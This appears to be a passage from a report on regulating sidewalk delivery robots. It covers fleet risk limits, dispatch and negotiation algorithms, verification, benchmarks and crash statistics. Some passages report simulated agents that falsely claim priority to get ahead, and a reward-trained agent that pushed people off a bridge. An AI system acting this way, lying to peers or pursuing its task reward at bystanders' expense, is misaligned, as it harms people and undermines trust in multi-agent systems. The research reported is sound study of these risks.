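The risk also falls unevenly, so a limit on the fleet's total risk would not protect someone who meets its robots often. A wheelchair user who passes four robots a day near home has 1,460 encounters a year. If each encounter carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, their chance of being injured that year is nearly 14%, while a neighbour who uses another street may face no risk.

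Even when they injure no one, the robots occupy the street for a growing share of the time. If 100 robots an hour cross the 30 m stretch one at a time at 2.2 m/s, a robot is on it for 38% of the hour.

These cases call for four limits on the fleet. The targets below are invented, and a city would have to choose its own.

| What the limit protects | Illustrative target | What the fleet must do |
|---|---|---|
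| A way through | 0.9 m free on a 1.8 m pavement | Never put two robots side by side, since (1.8 − 0.9) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 |
| The public as a whole | One injury a year from 1,000 passes a day | Keep the risk per pass to 1 in 365,000 |
| One person | A 1 in 1,000 chance of injury a year | At that risk per pass, meet the person about once a day at most |
| Use of the stretch without robots | Robots present for at most 10% of the time | Make no more than about 26 crossings an hour |

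No robot can check its fleet's total risk, encounters or crossings by itself, because they depend on what the other robots have done.

People on the pavement are exposed to the total risk from passing robots, whichever companies run them. An operator might object that limiting this total punishes success, since a fleet that doubles its deliveries has to halve its risk per pass. Risk per pass is the fairer figure for comparing two operators, but it doesn't measure people's total exposure. Separate limits for each operator are not enough. Glendale's programme allows each company 30 robots, and two robots from different companies can block a pavement as easily as two from the same company. At least the limits on width and crossings therefore have to apply to the street as a whole rather than to each operator.

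### How a dispatcher normally shares out the work

Fleet software usually aims to solve a standard problem that computer scientists call multi-agent pickup and delivery. They represent the map as a graph, a set of points joined by short paths, and requests arrive over time. A program assigns each request to a robot and plans routes so that no two robots occupy the same point at once or meet head-on along a path. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best solution quickly in every large case, so practical systems use good solutions that may not be the best.

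*CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) adds people to this problem. In its warehouse, workers load and unload the robots. A robot must stand still until a worker has arrived and finished, and in a narrow aisle it blocks every robot behind it. The software does not track the workers, because giving them all positioning devices would be expensive. It receives only a signal showing whether a robot is waiting for or dealing with a person. While the signal is on, the planner removes that robot and the point where it stands from the graph. The planner therefore treats people as delays of unknown length, and its objective is to complete as many tasks as possible.

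The planner has one second to find new routes when something changes. If it takes longer, the whole fleet stands still for the next step. The CARVS algorithm reduces these stoppages by improving on a simple method that sends each free robot to the nearest task. It gives an empty robot a random first task, which spreads the fleet out. It also lets two robots swap pickups if they are in each other's way, and sends a robot that cannot reach its goal to a waiting point.

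Li and colleagues simulated up to 100 robots and 50 workers on four maps, two of which represent real warehouses. With 100 robots on one of the real layouts, CARVS had about 90.6% fewer planning timeouts than the simple method. On the other, the swaps and waiting points at least doubled the number of completed tasks, and the random first task raised it by at least another 10%.

These results concern output, and the model assumes that robots and people never collide. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the robots detect people reliably and that workers can easily step through the gap between a robot and the shelves. The assumption may be reasonable for the workers in that warehouse, but it does not account for people who cannot step through the gap, such as wheelchair users.

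The objective could also harm workers. In the simulations, shortening the time a worker spent with each robot greatly reduced timeouts. Li and colleagues say that warehouses aim to keep workers fully engaged, which usually means employing fewer people than robots. A manager who used the model to raise output would have a reason to hurry the workers, and the objective would not include any resulting injuries.

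The waiting points are more useful for protecting third parties. CARVS uses only points that a robot can occupy without cutting the map in two. A delivery planner could apply the same test to a second map containing only routes at least 0.9 m wide. However, the guarantee holds for only one parked robot at a time. On the narrow pavement, a place by the wall and a place by the kerb each pass, but robots in both places block the street, so the planner would have to test all the parked robots together.

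A dispatcher could also require robots to reserve the narrow stretch before entering, and allow only one reservation at a time. The reservation ends when the robot reports that it has left. If the connection fails, robots outside stay out. If a robot breaks down inside, it keeps the reservation, so no second robot can pull up beside it. The dispatcher should keep other robots at the shop when the stretch is busy, because a queue at the entrance could block the pavement there.

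Stopping every robot after a timeout is safe in the simulated warehouse, but on the street it would cause the same trouble as a network failure.

### Robots that negotiate for their users

A dispatcher can decide which of its own robots goes first, but it has no authority over another company's. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) lets two robots settle such conflicts by negotiating according to their users' moral preferences. Each user has an ethical profile that lists dispositions, such as giving precedence to injured people, and grades the importance of each. The grades can differ between contexts, such as an airport and a hospital. Users also tell the robot which conditions apply to them, such as being elderly or in a hurry.

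Negotiation starts when two robots need the same thing at once, such as a lift with room for one wheelchair. One robot makes an offer, which states what it wants to do and discloses one of its user's conditions. The other robot scores the offer using its own user's grades:

utility = total grade of the sender's disclosed conditions − total grade of all the receiver's own conditions

If the result is positive, the robot receiving the offer accepts and lets the other go first. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer. Each robot discloses one more condition with each new offer, and the profiles remain private.

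In the paper's example, Bob is elderly and his flight is about to board, while Alice has an injured leg. Alice's profile gives elderly people a grade of 2 and people in an emergency a grade of 5, and her own needs add up to 4. Bob's robot first discloses his age. The utility is 2 − 4 = −2, so Alice's robot refuses and makes a counter-offer, which Bob's robot rejects. Bob's robot then also discloses his emergency. The utility is now 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, so Alice's robot gives way. When no offer succeeds, the robots use a fixed rule such as first come, first served.

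Memon and colleagues tested the system on two small wheeled robots, using every possible pair of ten invented users. The robots agreed in 77.8% of 180 airport runs and 73.3% of 180 hospital runs. For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result depended on the context. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most. A delivery robot travelling at 2.2 m/s would cover about 1.5 m during an average negotiation.

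All the outcomes matched those the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles, including the runs without agreement, in which neither profile favoured the other person. This shows that the software applies its rule correctly. No real users took part, so it is still unknown whether they would consider the results fair.

Negotiation becomes slow when people have many conditions to disclose. With 100 conditions each, all active, negotiation took an average of 11.5 seconds when the software ran on the robots. This is an extreme case, since the invented users had at most eight conditions.

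### Who speaks for a bystander without a profile?

Memon and colleagues consider only two robots at a time and no third parties. On the pavement, a robot carrying medicine and a robot carrying lunch could agree on which enters first while the wheelchair user is already coming the other way. The agreement might respect both customers' values and still leave the wheelchair user worse off.

One remedy would be for a robot to negotiate for bystanders using a default profile, but the acceptance rule handles missing information badly. If the profile has sensible grades but the robot has not detected any condition that applies to the bystander, the bystander's needs add up to 0, and any customer with one positively graded condition wins. If the profile is blank instead, every offer to the bystander scores 0 and fails. The bystander has no conditions to offer in return, so the fallback rule applies.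 Under first come, first served, a robot that arrived a second earlier would go ahead of the wheelchair user, despite its duty to yield.

The robot could avoid this by detecting people's disabilities or asking them to register, but then bystanders would have to give up some privacy to keep a right of way they already have.

Memon and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the rules that authorities lay down, and soft ethics, the preferences of individuals. Their robots negotiate only about soft ethics. If a clear way past counts as hard ethics, the robots must first discard every option that leaves less than 0.9 m, then negotiate over the rest. Nobody has to speak for a wheelchair user on that point, because the robots cannot bargain it away. Other limits, such as how long a pedestrian may reasonably have to wait, have not been fixed yet, and a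 city would need to consult the people affected before setting them.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) applies similar bargaining inside a single robot that several people want to use. The robot evaluates offers from each user's side in turn, and in simulation it responded within 1.5 seconds. Only registered users have profiles, so this system also leaves out bystanders.

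### False claims and shared accountability

Negotiation also depends on honest information. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, simulated five self-driving cars at a junction where the traffic light turned green for any car that announced priority, as an ambulance would. They ran each scenario 800 times. When an ordinary car falsely claimed priority, it reached its destination sooner on average, while the other cars, including a genuine priority car, took longer. A delivery robot could falsely claim to carry "urgent medicine" in the same way.

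The paper's framework, CAESAR, sets out how an agent should handle requests from other agents and from people. Its name refers to Julius Caesar, whom several senators killed together, so that it is hard to say which of them was accountable. A CAESAR agent has three layers:

- The local layer contains the agent's ethical rules, role and degree of autonomy. It rejects requests that break the rules and makes the final decision on the rest.
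- The settings layer checks whether a request meets the requirements for security, safety and privacy.
- The trust layer estimates how far to believe the sender, based on past dealings and the results of the other checks.

In one example, a robot in a care home receives a request to increase a patient's dose. If the new dose would be harmful, the local layer rejects the request. If the dose is within the permitted limits, the settings layer checks whether the sender has the authority to change it, and the trust layer assesses the sender's position and record. A delivery robot could handle a claim of urgency the same way, by checking whether a pharmacist approved the label and whether the operator's earlier claims were true.

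Each layer's output can be logged. If a robot accepted a false claim, investigators could then find out whether its rules were wrong, someone had lowered its security settings, or it had trusted a sender with a bad record. Frasheri and colleagues also recommend digital signatures on messages, so that senders cannot later deny sending them.

They say that CAESAR enables accountability but do not claim that it solves the problem. The junction simulation shows how much damage a lie can do, but the simulated cars did not calculate trust, so it provides no evidence that CAESAR would stop a liar.

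Investigators would need both robots' positions on a common clock to explain the blocked pavement, because each robot's log alone would show it leaving 1.2 m. If the robots belong to different companies, someone must be able to obtain both records.

### Cooperation between machines with different owners

Loke (2021) argues in *Designed to Cooperate* that machines in public spaces should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if problems arise. The proposal draws on Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Each machine would look for the action that would be best if they all took it, rather than the one that is best for itself given what the others do. For example, robots from different makers would travel in single file on a narrow walkway to leave room for pedestrians, even if this made their journeys longer.

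This test can detect the problem the robots' separate checks missed. One robot stopped by the kerb leaves enough room, but if every robot stops wherever it finds a space, they block the pavement. The test is less helpful for deciding which robot goes first. Two identical robots at opposite ends of the narrow stretch will reason the same way, so both will enter or both will wait. They also need a tie-breaking rule, such as priority for the lower serial number.

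Loke uses the stag hunt, an example from game theory, to show that cooperation can benefit everyone. Two hunters do best if they catch a stag together. Either could catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each therefore has good reason to cooperate if the other does.

Competition for pavement space may be harsher. In an invented example, two robots each earn 3 points if both queue and 2 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each robot earns more by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both queued than if both pushed ahead. Loke recognises that a cooperative machine may be at a disadvantage if others do not cooperate, and suggests that robots should have to be certified as cooperative before operating in public. Robots might also download shared rules from a city platform,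 which could manage reservations for the narrow stretch across all operators.

Loke made the proposal in a commentary and did not test it. Its effect also depends on who counts as "everyone" when the machines work out what everyone should do. Loke's examples leave room for pedestrians, but the principle mainly concerns cooperation between machines. Robots that took only one another into account could cooperate well and still travel in a long, closely spaced line that nobody could cross.

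### When designers want behaviour to emerge

A robot swarm has no central controller. Each robot chooses its next action from what it senses nearby, and perhaps from its neighbours' messages, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local interactions. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) explain that this raises a distinct problem because a swarm relies on emergent behaviour to do its work, so its designers want what engineers would treat as a bug in an ordinary system of several robots.

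Some harms are harder to remove when a swarm has no central dispatcher. If a dispatcher sends too many robots to a hospital entrance, an engineer can add a limit. A swarm might crowd the entrance because a rule draws robots towards waiting parcels, although nobody told them to gather there. Weakening the rule could disperse the crowd but also leave parcels uncollected. Swarms often behave partly at random, so the crowd may not form in every test. However, a decentralised swarm can carry on when individual robots fail, and it has no central computer whose failure would stop them all.

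Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarms in real-world use when they wrote. One of their fictional case studies describes courier robots that belong to local communities, with robots on every floor or street corner passing items to one another over longer distances. Winfield and colleagues rate the risk of collisions and blocked throughways as medium, and want designers to prevent the robots from gathering on roads or at places such as hospital entrances, but they do not specify the control rule. An engineer could make each robot move away when it detects several others nearby, but on a busy evening this might only move the cluster to the next doorway.

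For their principles, they adopt ten questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert. Three concern individual robots and seven concern the swarm.

| Issue | Question about each robot | Question about the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | — | Is this an ethical use of a swarm? |
| Law | — | Does it comply with the relevant laws and regulations? |
| Accountability | — | Is there a way to analyse its failures? |
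| User interaction | — | Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? |
| Physical harm | Can a robot harm people, animals or the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour harm them? |
| Behavioural harm | Can a robot's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make it unsafe? |
| Security | Can someone hack a robot? | Can someone subvert the emergent behaviour? |

Asking only about users is too narrow for deliveries, because a hospital visitor who cannot get through the entrance also needs a way to have the robots moved. In the courier example, the robots carry their owner's name and contact details, so the visitor would at least know whom to call.

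Winfield and colleagues apply the principles through six processes: stakeholder consultation and governance, ethical risk assessment, human monitoring and intervention, data logging, accident investigation, and reuse or recycling. Consultation begins before anyone designs the swarm. A group that might include community representatives, council officers, lawyers and regulators considers the idea and may reject it. If the project goes ahead, designers and stakeholders assess the risks together. They review the assessment after trials in simulation and with real robots.

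Once the swarm is running, a governance board supervises it. Its members are stakeholders, the head of the operations team and at least one independent expert, who acts as chair. The board can require changes to the operation, not just recommend them. During a probationary period, and again after a serious accident, it supervises the swarm closely and has direct access to the operating data. An independent team investigates accidents, and the operator must carry out its recommendations before the swarm returns to service. The logs cover the swarm as a whole as well as each robot, so investigators could trace how a group of robots blocked an entrance.

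Much of this would also suit a centrally dispatched fleet. But the board would need complaints and observations from the street as well as operating data, because the operating data would not include a visitor who saw the crowd and went home. The case studies are fictional, so there is no evidence yet of how well such a board would work.

### What each arrangement guarantees, and who answers for harm

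| | Central dispatch | Negotiation | Local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can guarantee to third parties | A maximum number of robots in a street, if every robot there obeys the dispatcher and reports its position correctly | Only what the robots may not bargain away | A margin around each robot, if its sensors work, but not the width that a group leaves free |
| What can defeat it | A lost position report or another operator's robot | A false claim or a bystander without a profile | Robots that interact in ways nobody foresaw |
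| Who should answer for harm | The operator of the dispatcher | The operators whose robots made the agreement, and anyone who made a false claim | The organisation that released the robots and the designers of their rules |

Central dispatch protects the wheelchair user best against a group of robots, because it can count them and keep some away. However, it may not have detected the wheelchair user, so each robot still needs a local rule for yielding to people. Negotiation is best used only to set the order in which robots from different operators use a space they have to share anyway. On the narrow pavement, a shared reservation system could admit one robot at a time, and the operators' robots could negotiate for the next turn. Whichever robot entered would still have to yield to the wheelchair user.

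Responsibility is hardest to assign when every machine has worked as designed. Suppose two companies' robots stop opposite each other and force a wheelchair user into the road. Each company can truthfully say that its robot alone would have left 1.2 m of clear pavement. Courts may have to decide who is legally liable, but moral responsibility does not depend on finding a robot that broke its rules.

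Some researchers want to treat the machines themselves as accountable. A common objection is that companies would then blame their robots. According to Frasheri and colleagues, these researchers reply that developers may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do. That argument has some force when one robot makes an unusual manoeuvre, but very little for cumulative harm, which an operator can predict by multiplying the number of passes by the risk per pass.

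The two companies chose how many robots to send, and the city chose to let both use the street. If the city has set a limit for the street and divided it between the companies, a company that exceeds its share should be held responsible for the result. If nobody has set a limit, both companies and the city should be held responsible for not setting one.

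## How to test whether the regulation works

A city that limits the robots in a street still has to find out whether the limit protects anybody. This means checking whether the system follows its rules, whether the rules are right, and whether people suffer less harm. One of these can be true when the others are not. A robot that always leaves 0.9 m of pavement free follows its rule, but the rule is wrong if some powered wheelchairs need 1 m. Even with the right width, wheelchair users may be no better off if they have stopped using the street because of the robots.

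Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property, can show that the software follows its rules. Test scenarios and the judgment of ethicists and affected people can show whether the rules are right. Only data collected on the street can show whether people suffer less harm.

### How model checking works

Model checking is the usual method of formal verification in machine ethics. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, then writes the required property in formal logic. A program explores every sequence of steps, and if one breaks the property, the program returns that sequence as a counterexample.

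The race for the narrow pavement makes a small invented example. Each of two robots is either outside the stretch, cleared to enter because it has found the stretch empty, or inside. The property is that both robots are never inside at once. A model checker would find this counterexample:

```
Start:               A outside, B outside
A finds it empty:    A cleared, B outside
B finds it empty:    A cleared, B cleared
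A enters:            A inside,  B cleared
B enters:            A inside,  B inside   (property broken)
```

If the engineer adds a reservation, so that a robot can be cleared only while the other is outside and has no clearance, only five of the nine combinations can occur, and none has both robots inside. The proof covers every order in which the two robots can act, including orders a tester might never try, but it does not cover a third robot from a company that ignores the reservations.

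### Proofs about ethical choices

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave a software agent a ranked set of ethical principles and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes one of their scenarios, in which an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's principles rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The available landing sites may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through the combinations of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

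The proof depends on the aircraft's beliefs, so if the aircraft wrongly believes that a field is empty, it can land on the people there without contradicting the proof.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied the consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and filters out the harmful ones. They rebuilt it in a form that a model checker could examine, and placed a robot that used it in a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its own target, but could not prove that the "humans" never fell in. They did prove that a "human" never fell in if the robot believed that this "human" was in danger and that the robot had a safe path to them.

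The condition hides a serious failure. The robot always moved first to a far corner, as close to its target as it could safely get, which put the hole between it and the second "human". A probabilistic model checker calculated a 0.719 probability that the second "human" would fall in. The theorem remained true because the robot had no safe path to them. Similarly, an engineer could prove that a delivery robot pulls in beside the wall whenever it can, even if the robot regularly stops where it can't. Anyone who relies on a conditional proof should therefore also check how often the condition holds.

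The 0.719 figure applies to the grid, not to real robots. The first "human" was always safe in the grid, but not always in the original trials with physical robots. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude model, in which the robot could reach any square in one step.

Another test left out the grid. The model checker gave the engine four abstract actions and covered every combination of four bad outcomes for each, 65,536 cases in all. The check proved that the engine chooses an action it predicts will lead to a human falling into the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This result is more general because it doesn't depend on where anyone stands. It still depends on the engine's predictions, so a robot that blocked a wheelchair user it had failed to detect would still satisfy an equivalent theorem about blocked pavements. The engine also looks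 only one action ahead, and people have to supply its priorities.

### What to prove when people disagree

An engineer cannot prove that a robot gives the right answer to a dilemma if people disagree about what that answer is. Dennis and Fisher suggest proving two other kinds of property.

One claim to test is that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, which a tester can check without agreeing with the theory. Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. A model checker tried the possible rankings of two or three tasks under each law and confirmed that the layer picks a task that violates the third law only if all the others violate the first or second.

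Properties of the other kind test the rules themselves in scenarios where people do agree. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work, a smart home that must get people out in a fire. They used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night, people need light to see the way out. Switching on the lights therefore counted as a small harm used as a means to safety, which the principle forbids, so the house would not evacuate people.

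Each value looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. They conclude that besides stakeholders approving a system's values, somebody has to check that the system meets plain requirements, such as always evacuating the house in a fire, day or night. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a later effect of the lights instead of a means to the evacuation.

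A delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose shopkeepers persuade the operator to give standing in a doorway a value of −1. Pulling into a doorway to let a wheelchair user pass then counts as a bad means to a good end, so the robot stays in the way. A suitable test would require the robot to clear the path whenever it has room, whatever values the operator has entered.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by supporters of machine ethics, argues for a stricter limit. It holds that a machine should not act autonomously in a domain where people have not reached a consensus on how it should behave. Taken literally, this could rule out most public robots, because people disagree about some part of how a robot should behave on any street. A narrower version seems more workable. People would settle contested matters in advance, such as how urgent a parcel is,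 and the robot would act alone only on what they had settled.

Rules also change from place to place. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a condition such as "night" to each set of values, and the system switches sets when the condition becomes true. A model checker can then verify that the most important values still apply in every context. An operator could use this to show that no city's settings switch off the requirement to leave people a clear way past, and repeat the check after every change.

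### The cloakroom tests

A proof applies to a model, so engineers also need to know whether real robots behave like the model. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared proof, simulation and physical trials for a swarm that fetches stored items in a cloakroom at public events. Five robots, each 25 cm across, wandered at random around a room 3.7 m square, looking for three carriers to bring to a deposit area. They had to meet these requirements:

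- No robot may enter a red zone, 85 cm by 185 cm, in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot may be in the amber zone, a 50 cm buffer around the red one.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary for over 10 seconds outside the deposit area.

With five robots, the last requirement allows none to be stationary, since one robot is already 20% of the swarm.

Abeywickrama and colleagues built a simple simulation and a more realistic one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise. They built a formal model from each simulation's data and examined it with a probabilistic model checker. The physical trials tested only the fire-exit requirement. Every run lasted 200 seconds.

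| Test | Runs | Presence of robots in the red zone |
|---|---:|---|
| Formal model from the simple simulation | 1,000 | 7% of the model's states |
| Formal model from the realistic simulation | 10 | 23% of the model's states (46 seconds per run) |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 seconds per run, or about 37% of the time |

All the tests showed that the robots broke the rule, as expected given that they moved at random and that one proposed remedy is a radio beacon to mark the exit for them. Two or more robots occupied the amber zone for 44 seconds per run in the physical trials, but only 11 seconds in the realistic simulation. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were only five physical runs. Even so, designers who had relied on the simulations would have underestimated how long the exit was obstructed.

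Tests corroborate one another when they have different weaknesses but produce the same result. These tests were only partly independent because the formal models were built from simulation data, so any mistake the simulators shared would also have been in the models. A failure is also easier to corroborate than a success. One robot in front of the exit proves that the swarm can break the rule, but even if all five physical runs had been free of violations, the true chance of a violation per run could still have been as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

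The method of measurement is worth copying in tests of delivery robots. Cameras around the room tracked the robots, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not affect the results. The cameras sometimes lost track of a robot, once for 22.8 seconds. No people took part, so the trials measured obstruction of an exit but not how people would have got out.

The requirements came from *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an assurance process that much of the same team had published a year earlier. It divides the development of a swarm into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, designing the emergent behaviour, verifying it and deploying the robots. Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that the swarm is safe enough for its setting. Designers must also plan for faults. For example, if communication fails completely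 in 10% of the robots, encounters with people must not increase by 10% or more.

Some AERoS requirements protect people directly. A robot must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a member of the public, and below 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker. If a child walks towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the lower limit keeps the closing speed below 1.35 m/s, just under the 1.41 m/s threshold from the crash-test model.

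Another requirement allows the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are, which would be unworkable on a pavement. It is also the only requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not test in simulation. A safety engineer reviewed the whole set, but the team had not yet worked through all six stages for any one system. It also left ethical requirements such as justice for later. AERoS is a good way to organise evidence about a fleet, but there is little evidence yet that it makes fleets safer.

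### What MoralityGym measures

Engineers can rarely prove much about a trained system, so they usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common score. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while a trolley heads for people, animals or other robots. The robot can pull levers, push somebody onto the track or do nothing. It earns points for reaching the goal, and the benchmark scores its moral conduct separately.

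The moral score uses a "morality chain", a strict ranking of norms. Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. The weights make a small improvement on a higher norm count for more than full compliance with everything below it. With two norms, and 0.01 as the smallest difference that matters, the formula is

score = (200 × higher norm + 1 × lower norm) / 201

In an invented delivery version, the higher norm is to block nobody and the lower norm is to arrive on time. A robot that never blocks anyone but is always late scores 200/201 (0.995), while one that is always on time but blocks somebody in one run out of 50 scores (196 + 1)/201 (0.980).

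Rosen and colleagues tested four trained agents and one that moved at random, and published scores for 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain. The agent trained only on the task reward scored lower than the random one in 12 of the 14. An agent whose reward included a penalty for moral violations scored highest in all 14, from 0.786 to 0.996. The other two agents used methods designed to keep such violations below a limit. One scored lower than the random agent in two combinations, and the other in 13.

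These results support the worry that a delivery reward alone teaches a robot to disregard other people. They are weaker evidence that penalties solve the problem, because Dargasz's reward-trained agent pushed people off a bridge after a small change to its map. High scores also need careful interpretation, since even the random agent scored 0.955 in one scenario, probably by seldom doing what the top norm forbids.

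The benchmark has little direct bearing on delivery, because its agents receive the exact position and type of every character and its dilemmas concern deaths on a railway, not blocked pavements. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force. But the scenarios are configuration files, so a researcher could write new ones with kerbs, prams and parked robots. Operators would also do well to report the task score and the moral score separately.

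### Judgments by ethicists and by people on the pavement

Someone still has to decide which behaviour is right in each scenario. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that Arkoudas and colleagues advocated. An ethicist and a machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

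Such a test can expose reasoning that no competent person would defend, but its result depends on which ethicist takes part and who writes the dilemmas. An ethicist may well approve if the description reads "a pedestrian approaches and the robot stops", but this leaves out where the robot stops, which would matter to a wheelchair user trying to get past.

People who share the pavement with the robots know things that the designers don't, but they disagree with each other. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East* reports one resident saying that the robots stop for people and move out of the way. In CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, the organiser of the Chicago petition said that when a robot came towards him with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way". The robot's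 log could have recorded that encounter as passing without a problem.

Neither these interviews nor the alderman's survey can show how common each experience is. A better test would be to recruit people in advance, including wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and parents with prams, and have them meet the robots on real pavements. Each person would report whether they got through, whether they had to change course and whether they thought the robot behaved acceptably.

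The panel's organisers should publish the results for each group separately. If five people in a panel of 100 use wheelchairs, 95% of the panel could approve of a robot that all five reject. On questions of access, the judgment of people who need the space should count for more than the panel's average. A panel is less useful for assessing the risk of rare injuries, because nobody can judge a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a few encounters.

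### One crash in a million miles

After a Coco robot shattered a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, the company said it was the first time in "more than one million miles of deliveries" that one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this" (CBS News, *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town*). That suggests a rate of about one such crash per million miles, but a single event is compatible with very different rates.

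Suppose that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, and that the distance is exactly one million miles. Let λ be the number of crashes to expect in that distance. A 95% interval leaves out rates so low that even one crash would be surprising, and rates so high that having only one would be surprising. Each limit allows a 2.5% chance:

Lower limit: 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

Upper limit: e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

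The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles.

This calculation assumes that somebody chose the distance beforehand, but the crash prompted the company to give the figure. Dividing the number of crashes by the distance travelled up to a crash tends to overestimate the rate. If a fleet averages one crash per million miles, there is a 63% chance that the first crash comes sooner than that, which makes the estimated rate too high. In one case out of ten it comes before about 105,000 miles, which gives an estimate of at least 9.5 crashes per million miles. Very early crashes give such large estimates that the theoretical average of the estimates is infinite. An interval that allows for stopping at the first crash runs from about 0.03 to 3.7.

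So far, the bias works against Coco, but the company probably benefits from the choice of category, because it described the type of crash after it had happened. Almost any unusual collision is the first of its kind if the category is narrow enough, and "a structure like this" excludes pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars.

Broader categories can give much higher rates. The Spokesman-Review reported that Coco and Serve robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago pavement in 2025, with "just a handful" of safety incidents according to the companies. If a handful means five, the rate is about 167 per million miles, with an interval from 54 to 389. This does not contradict Coco's statement, since the two figures measure different things. Some incidents did not involve harm to bystanders. Three Serve robots were lying on their sides after somebody had apparently flipped them, and a Coco robot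 ended up in a canal.

### What a city should count instead

Crash counts omit most of the harm that comes from obstruction. On the morning of 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots filled a pavement in Chicago's Lincoln Park. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The report mentions no collision, so the incident would not have counted towards a crash rate. It became public because a runner filmed it. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) covered residents' complaints about blocked pavements.

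Public databases also depend on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) records Coco's bus shelter crash from a single news report, and the database's editors created the entry 102 days after the crash. A low count of incidents may mean only that few journalists were interested.

A city therefore needs exposure data, which show how often the robots had an opportunity to cause harm. Miles travelled are a poor measure because a robot can travel a mile along an empty street without encountering anyone. The table lists alternatives.

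| Harm | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a person | Every contact, with the closing speed | Number of times a robot passes within 2 m of someone |
| Near miss | Emergency braking by robots and sudden swerves by people | The same number of passes |
| Blocked passage | Cases where somebody has less than 0.9 m to pass, and how long they wait | Passes through narrow stretches |
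| Crowding | Minutes with more robots in the street than the permit allows | Hours of operation |
| People staying away | Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians in the street | The same street at the same hours before the robots came |

The city should fix the reporting periods in advance and require a report even when nothing has happened. Operators can supply most of these figures as totals, without handing over footage of passers-by. But a robot cannot log a person it has failed to detect, so the city also needs its own observers at randomly chosen times. These observers would serve the same purpose as the cameras around the room in the cloakroom tests.

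To learn whether a rule reduces harm, the city also needs to compare streets with and without it. It could do this by introducing the rule first in randomly chosen streets. Suppose that robots block somebody in 20 out of every 1,000 passes and that a new rule halves this. The city would need about 2,400 passes in each group of streets for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the rule instead halved a rate of one crash per million miles, robots would have to travel about 47 million miles in each group. Both figures assume that events are independent. A one-year pilot could therefore show whether a rule keeps pavements clear, but almost certainly not whether it prevents rare crashes.

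### The evidence for each framework

The published tests of the machine ethics frameworks below went no further than the laboratory. City pilots involve real passers-by, but the rules the robots follow are seldom made public.

| Framework | Setting of the tests | Representation of third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced SLEEC rules, by De Sanctis and colleagues | Simulation and a laboratory demonstration | None; the tests concerned patients using the robot |
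| Consequence engine, by Winfield, Blum and Liu | Laboratory; proof and simulation by Dennis and colleagues | Robots played people |
| Ranked duties, by Bremner and colleagues | Proof and laboratory | A robot played a person |
| Ethical plan selection, by Dennis and colleagues | Proof | People on the ground, as facts in the model |
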